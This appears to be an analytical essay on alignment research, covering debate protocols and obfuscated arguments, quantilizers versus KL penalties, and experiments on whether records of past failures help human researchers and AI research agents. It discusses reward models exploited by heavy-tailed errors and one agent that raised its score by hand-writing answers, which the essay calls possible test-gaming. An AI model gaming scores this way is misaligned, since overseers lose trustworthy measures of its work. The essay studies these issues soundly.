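Most importantly, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that they can't all be true, so he can consistently reject the main claim. Alice can pick one and say that 90% is too low, but she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

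Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice does.

### The stability assumption

An honest Alice also has to be able to win, and for this she needs an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers that may contain random errors, and $M$ the rule that turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main question. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$,

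$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

If the chance that each subclaim is wrong is at most some small limit, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho$ times that limit.

Suppose 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and everyone agrees to go with the majority. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. Errors that always overturn the conclusion must therefore affect each of the 60 at least a quarter of the time on average, so $\rho$ is 4. But if a proof has 90 steps and needs all of them, one error at a random step always overturns the conclusion. Each step has only a 1 in 90 chance of being the wrong one, so $\rho$ is 90.

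Stability matters because a dishonest Bob can give the same answer that protects an honest Bob from obfuscation. If Alice presents a correct 90-step proof, he can claim that it certainly contains one mistake but that he doesn't know where. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 1/90 on each step, so Alice earns very little by correcting him, and he can defeat a sound proof.

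The protocol therefore rejects delicate arguments whether or not they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is the safer way to fail, since Alice still can't benefit from a false argument. But it means the method can't settle some questions that both debaters know the answer to.

### What remains unsolved

The first published proof for prover-estimator debate defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, which made the main theorem false as stated. Three researchers found the error, fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, and joined the paper as co-authors. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the forum post that introduced the protocol in June 2025, describes the older version, so the corrected paper is a better source on how the protocol addresses the obfuscated arguments problem.

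Even the corrected theorem has limits. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the right answers at every step, so nobody can run it. It shows that a good Bob exists but not that training would find him. The bound on his size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions and assumes that Bob has access to whatever Alice knows. Irving acknowledged that it would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

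Barnes, commenting on the post, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 write-up. In her view, ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated had always been a way to avoid being fooled. The difficult part was accepting honest arguments that are long and delicate, and the protocol rejects those. Another commenter suggested the result should still matter to most people who knew about the problem.

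Barnes is right about her examples, but a rule of ignoring everything suspicious might also reject the 60 studies, which the new protocol can accept. This helps with empirical questions, where people often have several independent reasons to believe something, but much less with mathematics.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) makes the boundary more exact and presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers, and she loses at once if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

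If Alice is lying about the 90 studies, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false answer. With three such levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching her. Each debate needs at most one human judgement, while the full tree contains $90^3 = 729{,}000$ claims. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

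Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use the human judge only by asking questions. When the best available breakdown of a problem has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of $\rho^d$ questions. For proofs in which every step is needed, that amounts to checking the whole tree. So the pessimism of 2020 was justified for delicate arguments, at least in this model. It would be too broad if applied to all debate, but Barnes and Christiano had made an exception for robust arguments, and the later protocols work within that exception.

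### How much did the 2020 write-up help?

Later researchers give Barnes's original post a good deal of credit. Brown-Cohen and Irving say it had already discussed the need for stability. The 2025 paper uses the post's example about primes and factors to explain what goes wrong, and thanks Barnes for "good probing on the stability requirement". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among its plan's requirements. Researchers would struggle to organise work around a problem described only as "debate didn't scale".

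Another explanation for the continuity is that Geoffrey Irving was involved throughout. He co-wrote the 2018 proposal, commented on drafts of the 2020 post, and co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 papers. He presumably didn't need the post to learn that the problem existed, since Barnes and Christiano say that he and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. Readers found they had no permission to open the document linked in support of this.

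For other people, the post was probably more important. It does not list any of the three researchers who later corrected the proof as participants, and they are unlikely to have learned much from a private document. The post also added evidence, which Irving's earlier warning had not provided, that people in ordinary debates could construct these arguments fairly reliably.

The 2020 post described the problem well, but that was not enough to solve it. The 2025 proof also relies on outcome indistinguishability, a notion from other theorists' work that does not appear in the post.

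The record for amplification is worse. When a reader asked how obfuscated arguments affect it, someone replied with a short explanation and promised a separate post. Another reader later couldn't find that post and asked whether obfuscated arguments were the main reason interest in amplification had declined, but nobody in the thread answered.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed quantilizers for cases in which a designer's stated goal leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with nothing in its goal about avoiding a crash. A system that searches for the best plan may well find one that crashes the market. Quantilizers limit how hard the system searches.

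A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the trades a careful human might make. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of action $x$, its new probability is $\pi_0(x)/q$ if it is kept and zero otherwise. So no action or outcome can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before.

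With $q = 0.1$, an outcome that originally had a one-in-a-million probability has a probability of at most one in 100,000, even if the stated goal ranks it above everything else. Expected harm of any kind also rises at most tenfold, so designers don't need to list what might go wrong. But the original distribution must be safe enough that ten times its risk is acceptable.

The guarantee also weakens if the system makes many separate choices. With $q = 0.1$ each time, six choices could make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely. To keep the cap at ten times, the system would have to quantilize over whole plans instead of individual steps.

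One critic on the Alignment Forum called quantilizers a failure for a different reason. He argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser limited to strategies with a short enough description, and that MIRI had already decided that restricting an AI's inputs and outputs was not a satisfactory way to control it. But he was considering a quantilizer that chooses among all possible strategies, most of which nobody has reason to trust. He compared how well the two systems achieve a goal, which doesn't refute the cap on a quantilizer's harm relative to a distribution of strategies that people do trust.

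### Is the KL penalty a better quantilizer?

The forum participant who thought that quantilizers survive in a training penalty called that penalty a more mathematically elegant version of the idea. During reinforcement learning, a model gets a score for each reply, and developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

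$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the reference model's probability of giving reply $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the trained model's.

Quantilizers and KL-limited models both start from a familiar distribution and allow only limited optimisation away from it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ makes every reply it keeps ten times as likely, so its KL divergence from the starting distribution is exactly $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. It can therefore fairly be compared with a model that may adopt any distribution within a KL limit of $\ln 10$.

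KL divergence is an average, however, and a model can stay within the budget while making a few replies enormously more likely. To raise the probability of an outcome from $b$ to $p$, the model has to spend at least

$$p\ln\frac{p}{b} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}.$$

For $b$ equal to one in a million and $p = 0.2$, the first term is $0.2 \times \ln 200{,}000 \approx 2.44$ and the second is $0.8 \times \ln 0.8 \approx -0.18$. The total is 2.26, which is within the budget. The largest $p$ within the budget is about 0.203, some 20,000 times what the quantilizer allows. This ratio grows as the outcome gets rarer.

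| Original probability | Highest probability with a quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | Highest probability with a KL budget of $\ln 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 0.43 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.20 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | about 0.13 |

These are the highest probabilities each method allows, and training won't necessarily reach them. Whether it does depends on the scores. In practice, developers usually set a price for divergence, $\beta$, instead of a fixed budget. The ideal result of training is then

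$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $R(x)$ is the score. If all other replies score the same, a one-in-a-million reply reaches a probability of 0.2 once its score is about $12.4\beta$ higher than theirs.

Limiting the scores restores a cap on how much more likely any reply can become. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $W$, the cap is a factor of $e^{W/\beta}$. To match the quantilizer's factor of ten, $\beta$ has to be at least $0.43W$. With $\beta = 0.1W$, the factor is about 22,000. A developer can therefore get Taylor's guarantee from a KL penalty, but only by choosing the scores and the penalty to produce it.

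The danger is greatest when the scores contain heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error of at least $V$ is $1/V^2$. Replies with errors of a million or more then have a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the reference model. A model that gives such replies one time in a thousand has a KL divergence of only about 0.02, yet its average score rises by at least 1,000, even if its replies are no better. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, equally rare replies would have errors of about seven, and the same change would raise the average by only about 0.007. Under either error distribution, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would give these replies a total probability of at most $10^{-11}$.

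In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general result that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can score arbitrarily high while staying close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. The reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors, so the result is a warning about what could happen with other sources of reward, but it does not show that current KL penalties fail this way.

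The participant who made the comparison saw another weakness. If developers train a model in several stages and measure each stage's divergence only from the model produced by the previous stage, the final model can end up far from the original. This would weaken a quantilizer too, because five stages, each capped at a factor of ten, together allow a factor of 100,000.

The KL penalty may have spread because it fits easily into ordinary training and takes account of how much better one reply is than another, whereas a quantilizer uses only their order. It may well be the better method for someone who mainly wants fluent and useful replies. But it is a worse safeguard against rare, disastrous replies that wrongly score highly, unless the developer also limits the scores. Drawing ten replies from the reference model and returning the one with the highest score is a simple method that does keep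 the cap, since a one-in-a-million reply then has at most a ten-in-a-million chance of being returned.

By the definitions used earlier, quantilization is an absorbed idea, but its guarantee was not carried over. According to the same participant, developers usually added the KL penalty to keep replies from turning into nonsense, not out of concern for alignment. They were solving a different problem from Taylor's and had no particular reason to check whether her guarantee still held. Debate, by contrast, came back because theorists had a new tool and a precise problem to apply it to, so they had to say which arguments the new protocol could handle.

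## Does an incomplete record make human researchers repeat old failures?

The usual argument for recording failed ideas is that newcomers will otherwise waste time on them. A researcher thinks of a proposal, works on it for several months, and runs into a flaw that somebody else found years earlier and never wrote up. This has surely happened. But as a general reason to keep records, it depends on five premises:

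1. Researchers often drop ideas without recording why.
2. Newcomers would think of many of the same ideas and try them.
3. If a record existed, newcomers would look for it and find it.
4. They would believe it and change their plans.
5. The time saved would be worth more than the time people spend writing and reading the record, plus the value of any good attempts it wrongly discourages.

The first premise is probably true for alignment, since even the yearly reviews of active agendas rarely explain why an agenda ended. But the argument also needs the other four premises. For example, even a complete archive would not prevent repetition if nobody consulted it.

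### Do newcomers have the same ideas?

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), alignment researcher johnswentworth argues that most newcomers to the field begin with the same few flawed proposals. He had spent that summer training about a dozen newcomers. He guesses that about 75% of those who come from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help with alignment, for instance by interpreting another AI or pointing out problems in its plans. People with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what somebody wants from how they behave, or its cooperative version, CIRL. His own first idea, in notes he dates to about 2016 and 2017, was a variant of CIRL. He describes all of this as highly subjective and tentative.

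He publicly admitted that he had repeated earlier work, but searching for his idea first might not have stopped him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published CIRL in 2016 as a promising proposal, so finding their paper might well have encouraged him. A list of existing proposals wouldn't have helped him much without an account of their weaknesses.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has something closer to a count, from a contest it ran on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to answer honestly when it has information its overseers lack. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in the room. They want its answers to reflect the information the model has. But a reporter could instead answer with whatever a person watching the video would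 believe, and its answers would match those of the intended reporter whenever people could check them. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the old scene in front of the camera, this reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

Contestants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest kind of reporter. ARC then looked for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the method would produce the other kind. It received 197 proposals and says most explored approaches it had already considered. The proposals converged more than ARC had expected, and a fairly short catalogue of strategies and counterexamples covered about 90% of them.

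This is good evidence that capable people independently reach the same ideas, though the contestants were answering the same brief, which probably made their proposals more alike. It is weaker evidence about missing records, because ARC doesn't say how many of the familiar approaches it had already described in public and how many only its own researchers knew about. A fuller record could have helped only with the approaches that weren't yet public.

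It can also be hard to say whether two ideas failed in the same way. Some contestants proposed penalising the reporter for drawing on too much of the model's internal activity. One version failed because of a counterexample that had an identical structure to one ARC had published but was "not technically the same". ARC was unsure whether to give such entries a prize. Anyone counting repeated failures across the field would have to make many such decisions.

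### Would they look for a record and find it?

ARC's ELK contest was close to an ideal test of this, because contestants had every reason to check the known counterexamples. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each entry to handle all the counterexamples ARC had described so far, and it summarised them. Some entries still failed on a counterexample that was already on the list.

These entries rewarded reporters whose answers varied with what was happening in the world. The reasoning was that an honest reporter's answers change when someone steals the diamond, even if the picture stays the same. But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers too, by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that fit the picture. ARC had listed this problem, so it gave the best of these entries an honourable mention worth $1,000 instead of a full prize.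 The contestants may have missed the counterexample or thought they had answered it.

Most newcomers have less reason to search, and some hear advice against it. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, from a series of forum posts on interpretability, reports that people in the AI safety interpretability community often tell junior researchers to start on projects instead of concentrating on the literature. It also claims that the community has "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" earlier academic work.

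The longest example in *EIS V* concerns superposition, the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders. Safety researchers called a neuron that responds to several unrelated things "polysemantic". Other researchers had been writing about "entangled" representations since at least 2012 and had published a survey of that work. Related work appeared under the names "distributed coding" and "semantic bottlenecking". Later, safety researchers designed a network in which neurons compete, to make each one easier to interpret. *EIS V* points out that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had used a form of the same technique.

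The safety researchers seem to have known about the entanglement literature, and *EIS V* acknowledges that one of their later papers discussed it much more thoroughly. The harm *EIS V* describes comes mostly from the split vocabulary, because a newcomer who searches for "superposition" may find very little of what people learned about "entanglement". *EIS V* makes a similar complaint about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's knowledge without labels. CCS trains a probe, but its name doesn't indicate this, and the paper that introduced it did not engage with earlier work on probing, so someone looking up past problems with probes might miss it.

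Several commenters disputed these charges. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of the examples, and another said reframing an old idea was valuable in itself. But another commenter agreed with the post and had seen the same thing in research on how AI systems could learn human values. Even if *EIS V* is right about every example, it describes repeated work, not repeated failures, and some of that work went well.

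The direct evidence from alignment is anecdotal, mainly one experienced researcher's impressions, the results of one contest and some disputed cases of duplication. It makes repetition quite plausible but doesn't show how often researchers repeat a failure or how much time they lose, which may be only a few days for a contest entry.

### What medicine has measured

Repetition is easier to measure in medicine, because researchers can usually tell when two trials have tested the same treatment for the same purpose. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research in reports of randomized, controlled trials* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) covered 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004, drawn from 227 meta-analyses that each combined at least four trials. For each trial, Robinson and Goodman checked which of the trials published more than a year earlier were cited in its report.

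The median report cited 21% of the earlier trials. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. Researchers didn't seem to pick the largest trials. The median number of earlier trials cited was two, regardless of how many there were to cite. If people use a failure record the same way, adding entries will not make them read more of it.

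Robinson and Goodman could not tell why researchers left out earlier trials. Some may have considered those trials when planning a study but not mentioned them in the report, so the figures probably overstate how much researchers didn't know. Even so, a missing citation makes earlier work harder for later researchers to find. In *Citation networks of related trials are often disconnected*, Robinson, Dunn and colleagues examined whether readers can get from one trial to related ones by following citations. Where the network has a gap, a reader can check every reference and still never reach the trials on the other side.

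The best-known case involves aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during and after surgery. In 2005, Fergusson and colleagues analysed the reports of 64 trials. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, they found that researchers kept running trials long after strong evidence had shown that the drug substantially reduces the need for blood transfusions. Between 1987 and 2002, the share of relevant earlier reports that new ones cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%. One trial was 28 times the median size, but only 7 of the 44 later reports cited it, and none cited the systematic reviews that had already combined the evidence.

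All of this evidence was in print, so publishing a result doesn't stop people from repeating the work. This result was also a success, which researchers have more reason to advertise than a failure. Testing Treatments blames the funders, ethics committees and journals as well as the researchers, since any of them could have asked what earlier trials had found. Alignment has fewer such checkpoints. An independent researcher can start on an old idea without asking anybody, although one who wants a grant must persuade a funder.

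### Would they believe it, and should they?

A newcomer who finds a record may still decide to try the idea. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the record's verdict is, and commenters on johnswentworth's post disagreed about this. One commenter worried that researchers reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is. If so, the field could end up with half-developed proposals, each dropped at the first sign of a possible failure.

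He replied that newcomers often miss the point of a counterexample. They object that the particular failure is unlikely, but a plan that breaks at the first surprise will probably break at others that nobody has thought of. Another commenter, Quintin Pope, answered that reasoning correctly about these things without experiments is very hard, and that the alignment community's reasons for dismissing ideas are often wrong. johnswentworth conceded that in such a young field nobody can prove beyond doubt that an approach fails. He still thought most people should ignore approaches that are unlikely to work, with perhaps one or two people working on each.

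This seems a sensible way to divide up effort, but it requires people to know which ideas are merely unlikely to work. The post shows how easily that information gets lost. It lists training an AI to help with alignment among the bad ideas. A commenter, evhub, thought such proposals were perfectly reasonable, and that the only problem was that each was a whole research topic and not yet a specific idea. By the following year, OpenAI's Superalignment team was working towards an automated alignment researcher, although this doesn't show that the approach works. A newcomer who had read only "bad idea" in 2022 would not have known that well-informed people disagreed.

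A verdict can also rest on a misunderstanding of the proposal. One contestant complained that ARC had grouped their entry with others that failed for a reason that didn't apply to it. Someone replying for ARC said they had misremembered the entry in an earlier answer and that ARC might have misunderstood it, then described the version ARC had in mind and why it would fail. The contestant explained how the actual proposal differed, and the person replying for ARC asked for more detail. The two sides could at least find out where they disagreed, because ARC had published its reasons as well as its list of winners.

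### Letting people retrace dead ends

People who repeat a failed idea may learn something from it. johnswentworth estimates that newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work, and thinks they get there much faster if they look hard for problems in their own plans. In his training programme, participants looked for these problems mostly with one another. He gave them little feedback on their ideas so that they wouldn't come to rely on his judgement. He thinks the programme saved the typical participant about three years, though he had no comparison group.

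If he is right, a record that reveals the flaw spoils a useful exercise. ARC seems to have viewed its contest in a similar way. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that ARC did not intend to reward only ideas that were new to it. ARC gave out $274,000 in prizes, in effect paying some people to rediscover what it already knew.

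But a newcomer can get this sort of practice in a few days by sketching a proposal and trying to break it. Spending three months building software around the same proposal would probably teach them more about the software than about the proposal. johnswentworth himself suspects that people mature more slowly as researchers when they concentrate on the technical details of one approach. Newcomers can also try an idea before they look it up, then check the record to see whether they found the known flaw, missed it, or found a new one.

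Retrying a rejected idea may also show that it was wrongly rejected. Radford Neal suggested, in another comment on the post, that the field may sometimes need someone who can see what is wrong with a standard objection rather than another new idea. He thought people would find it easier to question an objection they had read in a paper than one they had heard from a mentor. Another commenter, GeneSmith, pointed out that once researchers have heard a plausible explanation of why something fails, they are less likely to notice an error in the explanation. This gives an advantage to a team that has never heard it.

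That advantage helps the field only if the team writes up what it finds. If the team gets the same idea to work and publishes, other people can compare its version with the one that failed. If it fails too and moves on without publishing, the field has spent effort on two attempts and has a record of neither. Repetition is therefore a good way to check old verdicts only where people already keep records.

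### What a wrong verdict costs

An example shows how the gains and losses might compare. The numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose that twenty teams each have a 20% chance of trying an idea that has already failed, and that each attempt takes three researcher-months. Without a record, we would expect four attempts, which would take 12 researcher-months in total. A record that prevents half of these attempts saves six months. If people spend 2.5 months writing and reading it, the net saving is 3.5 months.

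Suppose that one verdict in ten is wrong, and that each good attempt the record prevented would have been worth 20 months of work. This is the attempt's full value, without subtracting the time it would have taken, because the six months saved already include that time. There is a 10% chance that the record has prevented two good attempts, so the expected loss is $0.1 \times 2 \times 20 = 4$ months. This leaves the field half a month worse off than if nobody had written the record.

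In general, if a record prevents $n$ attempts, its net benefit in months is

$$n(c - eV) - K,$$

where $c$ is the cost of an attempt, $e$ is the chance that the verdict is wrong, $V$ is the value of a good attempt, and $K$ is the cost of writing and reading. With the numbers above, the record breaks even when just under 9% of verdicts are wrong. Above 15%, $eV$ is larger than $c$, so every attempt it prevents makes things worse on average. A popular and persuasive record would then do more harm than one that nobody read.

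The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. If a team also learns something worth a month from a failed attempt, the record saves only four months, and the net loss grows to 2.5 months. But two teams are expected to try the idea despite the record, and if one of them discovers that the verdict was wrong, the field loses much less than assumed in the example. Nobody knows what share of alignment verdicts are wrong, and 20 months could be far too low for an idea that turned out to matter.

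The writer of a record can lower the error rate, mainly by stating the range of models, tasks and assumptions for which someone has shown the failure. A narrower verdict is less likely to be wrong, but it will deter fewer people and take a little longer to write. The last column of the table assumes that it prevents 1.5 attempts instead of two, takes half a month longer, and is wrong one time in fifty.

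| Researcher-months | Broad verdict, never wrong | Broad verdict, wrong 1 time in 10 | Scoped verdict, wrong 1 time in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by preventing attempts | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Spent on writing and reading | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Expected loss of good attempts | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Net benefit | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

A record that states the scope of a failure saves less time than a blanket verdict, but it is still better overall. In 2020, for example, "debate doesn't work" would have been a shorter and more memorable verdict on debate between AI systems than Barnes and Christiano's narrower one, but it would also have ruled out the robust arguments that later protocols can handle.

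The earlier aprotinin trials had settled whether the drug reduces transfusions, but not whether it is as safe as the alternatives. Hébert, Fergusson and colleagues (2014), in *Regulatory decisions pertaining to aprotinin may be putting patients at risk*, note that two other drugs, tranexamic acid and aminocaproic acid, also reduce the need for transfusion. *A Comparison of Aprotinin and Lysine Analogues in High-Risk Cardiac Surgery* reports a trial of all three. Within 30 days, 6.0% of the patients who received aprotinin had died, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% of those who received the other drugs. The relative risk of death with aprotinin was 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.22), and the investigators concluded that surgeons should not use it in high-risk heart operations.

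A record containing only "aprotinin works, no more trials needed" would have been right about transfusions, but it might have discouraged the trial that found the extra deaths. Fergusson, who had criticised the redundant trials in 2005, was an investigator on that trial.

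## Do AI research agents do better when they are given past failures?

Testing whether a record of past failures helps an AI research agent is fairly easy, because people can give the same model the same task twice, once with the record and once without. Nobody can rerun a human researcher's year of work this way. Two papers from 2026 report such experiments. The experiments are small, and nearly all their tasks are scored automatically, but they are more direct evidence than the anecdotes about human alignment researchers.

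### What failed runs cost

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 agent runs by 21 models, collected by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Runs that never reached a task's reference score used 59.2% of the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and 90.2% of the money. The paper presents this as a result of lost records, since agents that can't see earlier failures have to rediscover every dead end. This is the finding people are most likely to quote, but it doesn't come from comparing agents with and without access to past failures.

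The figure shows that failure is expensive, but not that agents repeat one another's failures. The cost would look the same whether ten agents made the same mistake or failed in ten different ways, and in the second case a record of one attempt would not have prevented the other nine failures. METR also deliberately gives many agents the same task to measure how often they succeed, so it is unsurprising that the agents worked in isolation.

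The comparison also mixes very different tasks. According to the paper's introduction, the runs come from RE-Bench, which has seven research engineering tasks, but the appendix breakdown covers 228 tasks. On RE-Bench, 73.4% of runs fell short of the reference score, compared with 0.7% on a set of well-defined tasks. Most failures therefore come from long, difficult tasks, which would be expensive even if the agent succeeded.

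Some of the averages are also inconsistent. In the appendix, 31.6% of runs score below the reference and use an average of 2.58 million tokens each, while the others average 300,000. At those averages, the failed runs would use about 80% of all tokens, not 59.2%.

Agents used 14.4% of tokens on runs that re-derived solutions other agents had already found. This is the closest available measure of repetition, but it covers only repeated successes. A further 44.8% went to runs that made no measurable progress, and nobody has counted how many of those runs repeated the same failed approach. The appendix describes failed exploration more carefully than the introduction does, as useful work that becomes waste only if the next agent has to repeat it.

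### Can agents find a failure in a record?

Liu and colleagues first tested whether agents could use a failure record by asking them 35 questions about what earlier agents had tried on the seven RE-Bench tasks and why it had failed. Some agents had a structured record compiled from the official solution and the logs of earlier runs. Others had the official code and a write-up of the solution in the style of a published paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and a stronger model graded each answer as right, partly right or wrong.

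Agents with the record scored 28.5 out of 35 (81.4%), and those without it scored 5.5 (15.7%). The write-up left out failures by design, so agents without the record had almost no way to find them. The result mainly shows that an agent can find a particular failure in a long record, although agents with the record still lost nearly a fifth of the marks.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues inserted into each of 23 records a claim recommending an approach that the same record listed as a dead end, to see whether an AI reviewer would notice the contradiction. The reviewer flagged all 23, but its verdict barely changed. In 22 cases it called the problem critical but still gave the record 3 or 4 out of 5 on the relevant criterion, where its instructions called for 1 or 2.

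The paper also reports that agents reproduced published results more successfully from its structured records than from papers and code (64.4% against 57.4%). The advantage came mostly from settings and other details that the published papers had left out, so the result is only weak evidence on whether past failures help agents.

### Five tasks with and without the record

The most relevant experiment used five RE-Bench tasks. Two agents received the official solution and had to beat its score, with eight hours and $50 of model use each. One agent also had the paper-style write-up, while the other also had the record, including what earlier agents had tried and abandoned. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did each task once.

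The agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks but finished ahead on only three. If the record made no difference, the agent would still finish ahead on at least three of five tasks half the time, but it would make a useful first move sooner on all five only about one time in 32. So the evidence for a faster start is stronger than the evidence for a better result, though the researchers had to judge from the logs what counted as a useful first move.

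In one task, agents had to restore a language model's performance after someone had shuffled the 50,257 rows of the table it uses to represent pieces of text. After 19 minutes, the agent without the record tried to work out the original order, but gave up because its answer contained only 43 different values. At 350 minutes it wrote a new program and tried the same thing again, apparently having forgotten the first attempt. The agent with the record never tried this approach, which was marked there as a dead end. A private notebook would have helped the first agent just as much as the record, since it was repeating its own failure.

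In another task, agents had to write a program that got GPT-3.5, a much older model, to solve 165 programming problems in Rust. An earlier agent had written some of the answers by hand for problems it recognised. Its attempt scored 0.097, below the reference score of 0.127, so it would have looked like a failure in a bare list of results. The record instead described the approach as a promising direction and included a warning that better prompts for GPT-3.5 would not achieve much.

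The agent with the record was planning a library of handwritten answers within ten minutes, and by 269 minutes it had 78 problems right. The other agent worked on prompts for hours and got no more than 39 right until it found the same trick at 395 minutes, which raised its score to 68. The record saved the first agent about six hours, and the useful part of the record was somebody's interpretation of a poor score.

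It is doubtful, though, whether handwritten answers are in the spirit of a task about getting GPT-3.5 to write code. If they aren't, the record passed on a way of gaming the test. Anyone who collects failures for agents to read can expect this, because an agent looking for anything that raises the score will find shortcuts as useful as real improvements.

### How the record held back a stronger model

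On the remaining two tasks, the agent without the record did better. The clearer case is a program that runs on a GPU. It keeps a running total of 100 million whole numbers, adding each one only if an odd count of positive numbers came before it. Given 3, −1, 4, 2, −5, it skips the 3, adds the −1 and the 4, skips the 2 and adds the −5. The running totals are 0, −1, 3, 3 and −2.

A GPU is fast because it works on many blocks of the list at once. Here, the numbers to add in each block depend on how many positive numbers the earlier blocks contain. The official solution handles this dependency in three passes over the data. The first finds whether each block starts on an odd or an even count, the second computes totals within blocks, and the third adds in the totals from earlier blocks. The score is the logarithm of the running time in milliseconds, so lower is better.

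The agent with the record scored 0.47 after 11 minutes, using a design suggested in the record in which each block reads results that earlier blocks have already produced. The other agent worked from first principles and first ran the scoring program at minute 37, scoring 0.38. It then noticed that every number in the test lay between −10 and 9, so each could be stored in 8 bits instead of 32. Making that change and one other cut the data the GPU had to move from about 2 gigabytes to half a gigabyte. This agent took the lead after about 75 minutes and kept it.

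The record didn't mention compression. The agent that had the record considered this better idea once, at minute 40, but never tried it. It already had a plan with some evidence behind it, and it spent the later part of the run fixing errors in a design based on the record.

Liu and colleagues repeated the task with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the result reversed. Both agents only adjusted the program's settings instead of redesigning it. One setting controls how far ahead the GPU fetches data. The agent without the record assumed that higher values were better, tried mostly those, and ended at about 0.64, no better than the official solution on that machine. The agent with the record tried values of 4 and 8 and reached 0.27.

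The same reversal happened on the other task the record-holding agent lost, training a model to fill in missing words without several of the usual building blocks. Lower scores are better on this task too.

| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (older) | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (newer) | 0.69 | 1.02 |

The newer model came up with its own design when it didn't have the record, and spent the full eight hours tuning it. When it had the record, it built and trained the alternative designs mentioned there, but none of them beat the basic design. The older model treated those alternatives as backups and spent about seven hours on a single design.

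Liu and colleagues conclude that a record helps an agent more when it contains things the agent couldn't have found alone. This is plausible, and the logs support it. But each number in the table comes from a single run, and runs of the same agent can differ a lot, so a few repeats might well change the pattern.

Part of the problem may also lie in how the researchers edited the record, since leaving out successes can make a task look harder than it is. To stop agents copying a winning solution, they removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the reference score. A reader of the remaining record could easily conclude that no earlier agent had beaten it, and several agents reasoned from an apparent limit of this kind. For the missing-words task, the record quoted in the paper contains both the claim that no earlier run had beaten the reference and the claim that one design had.

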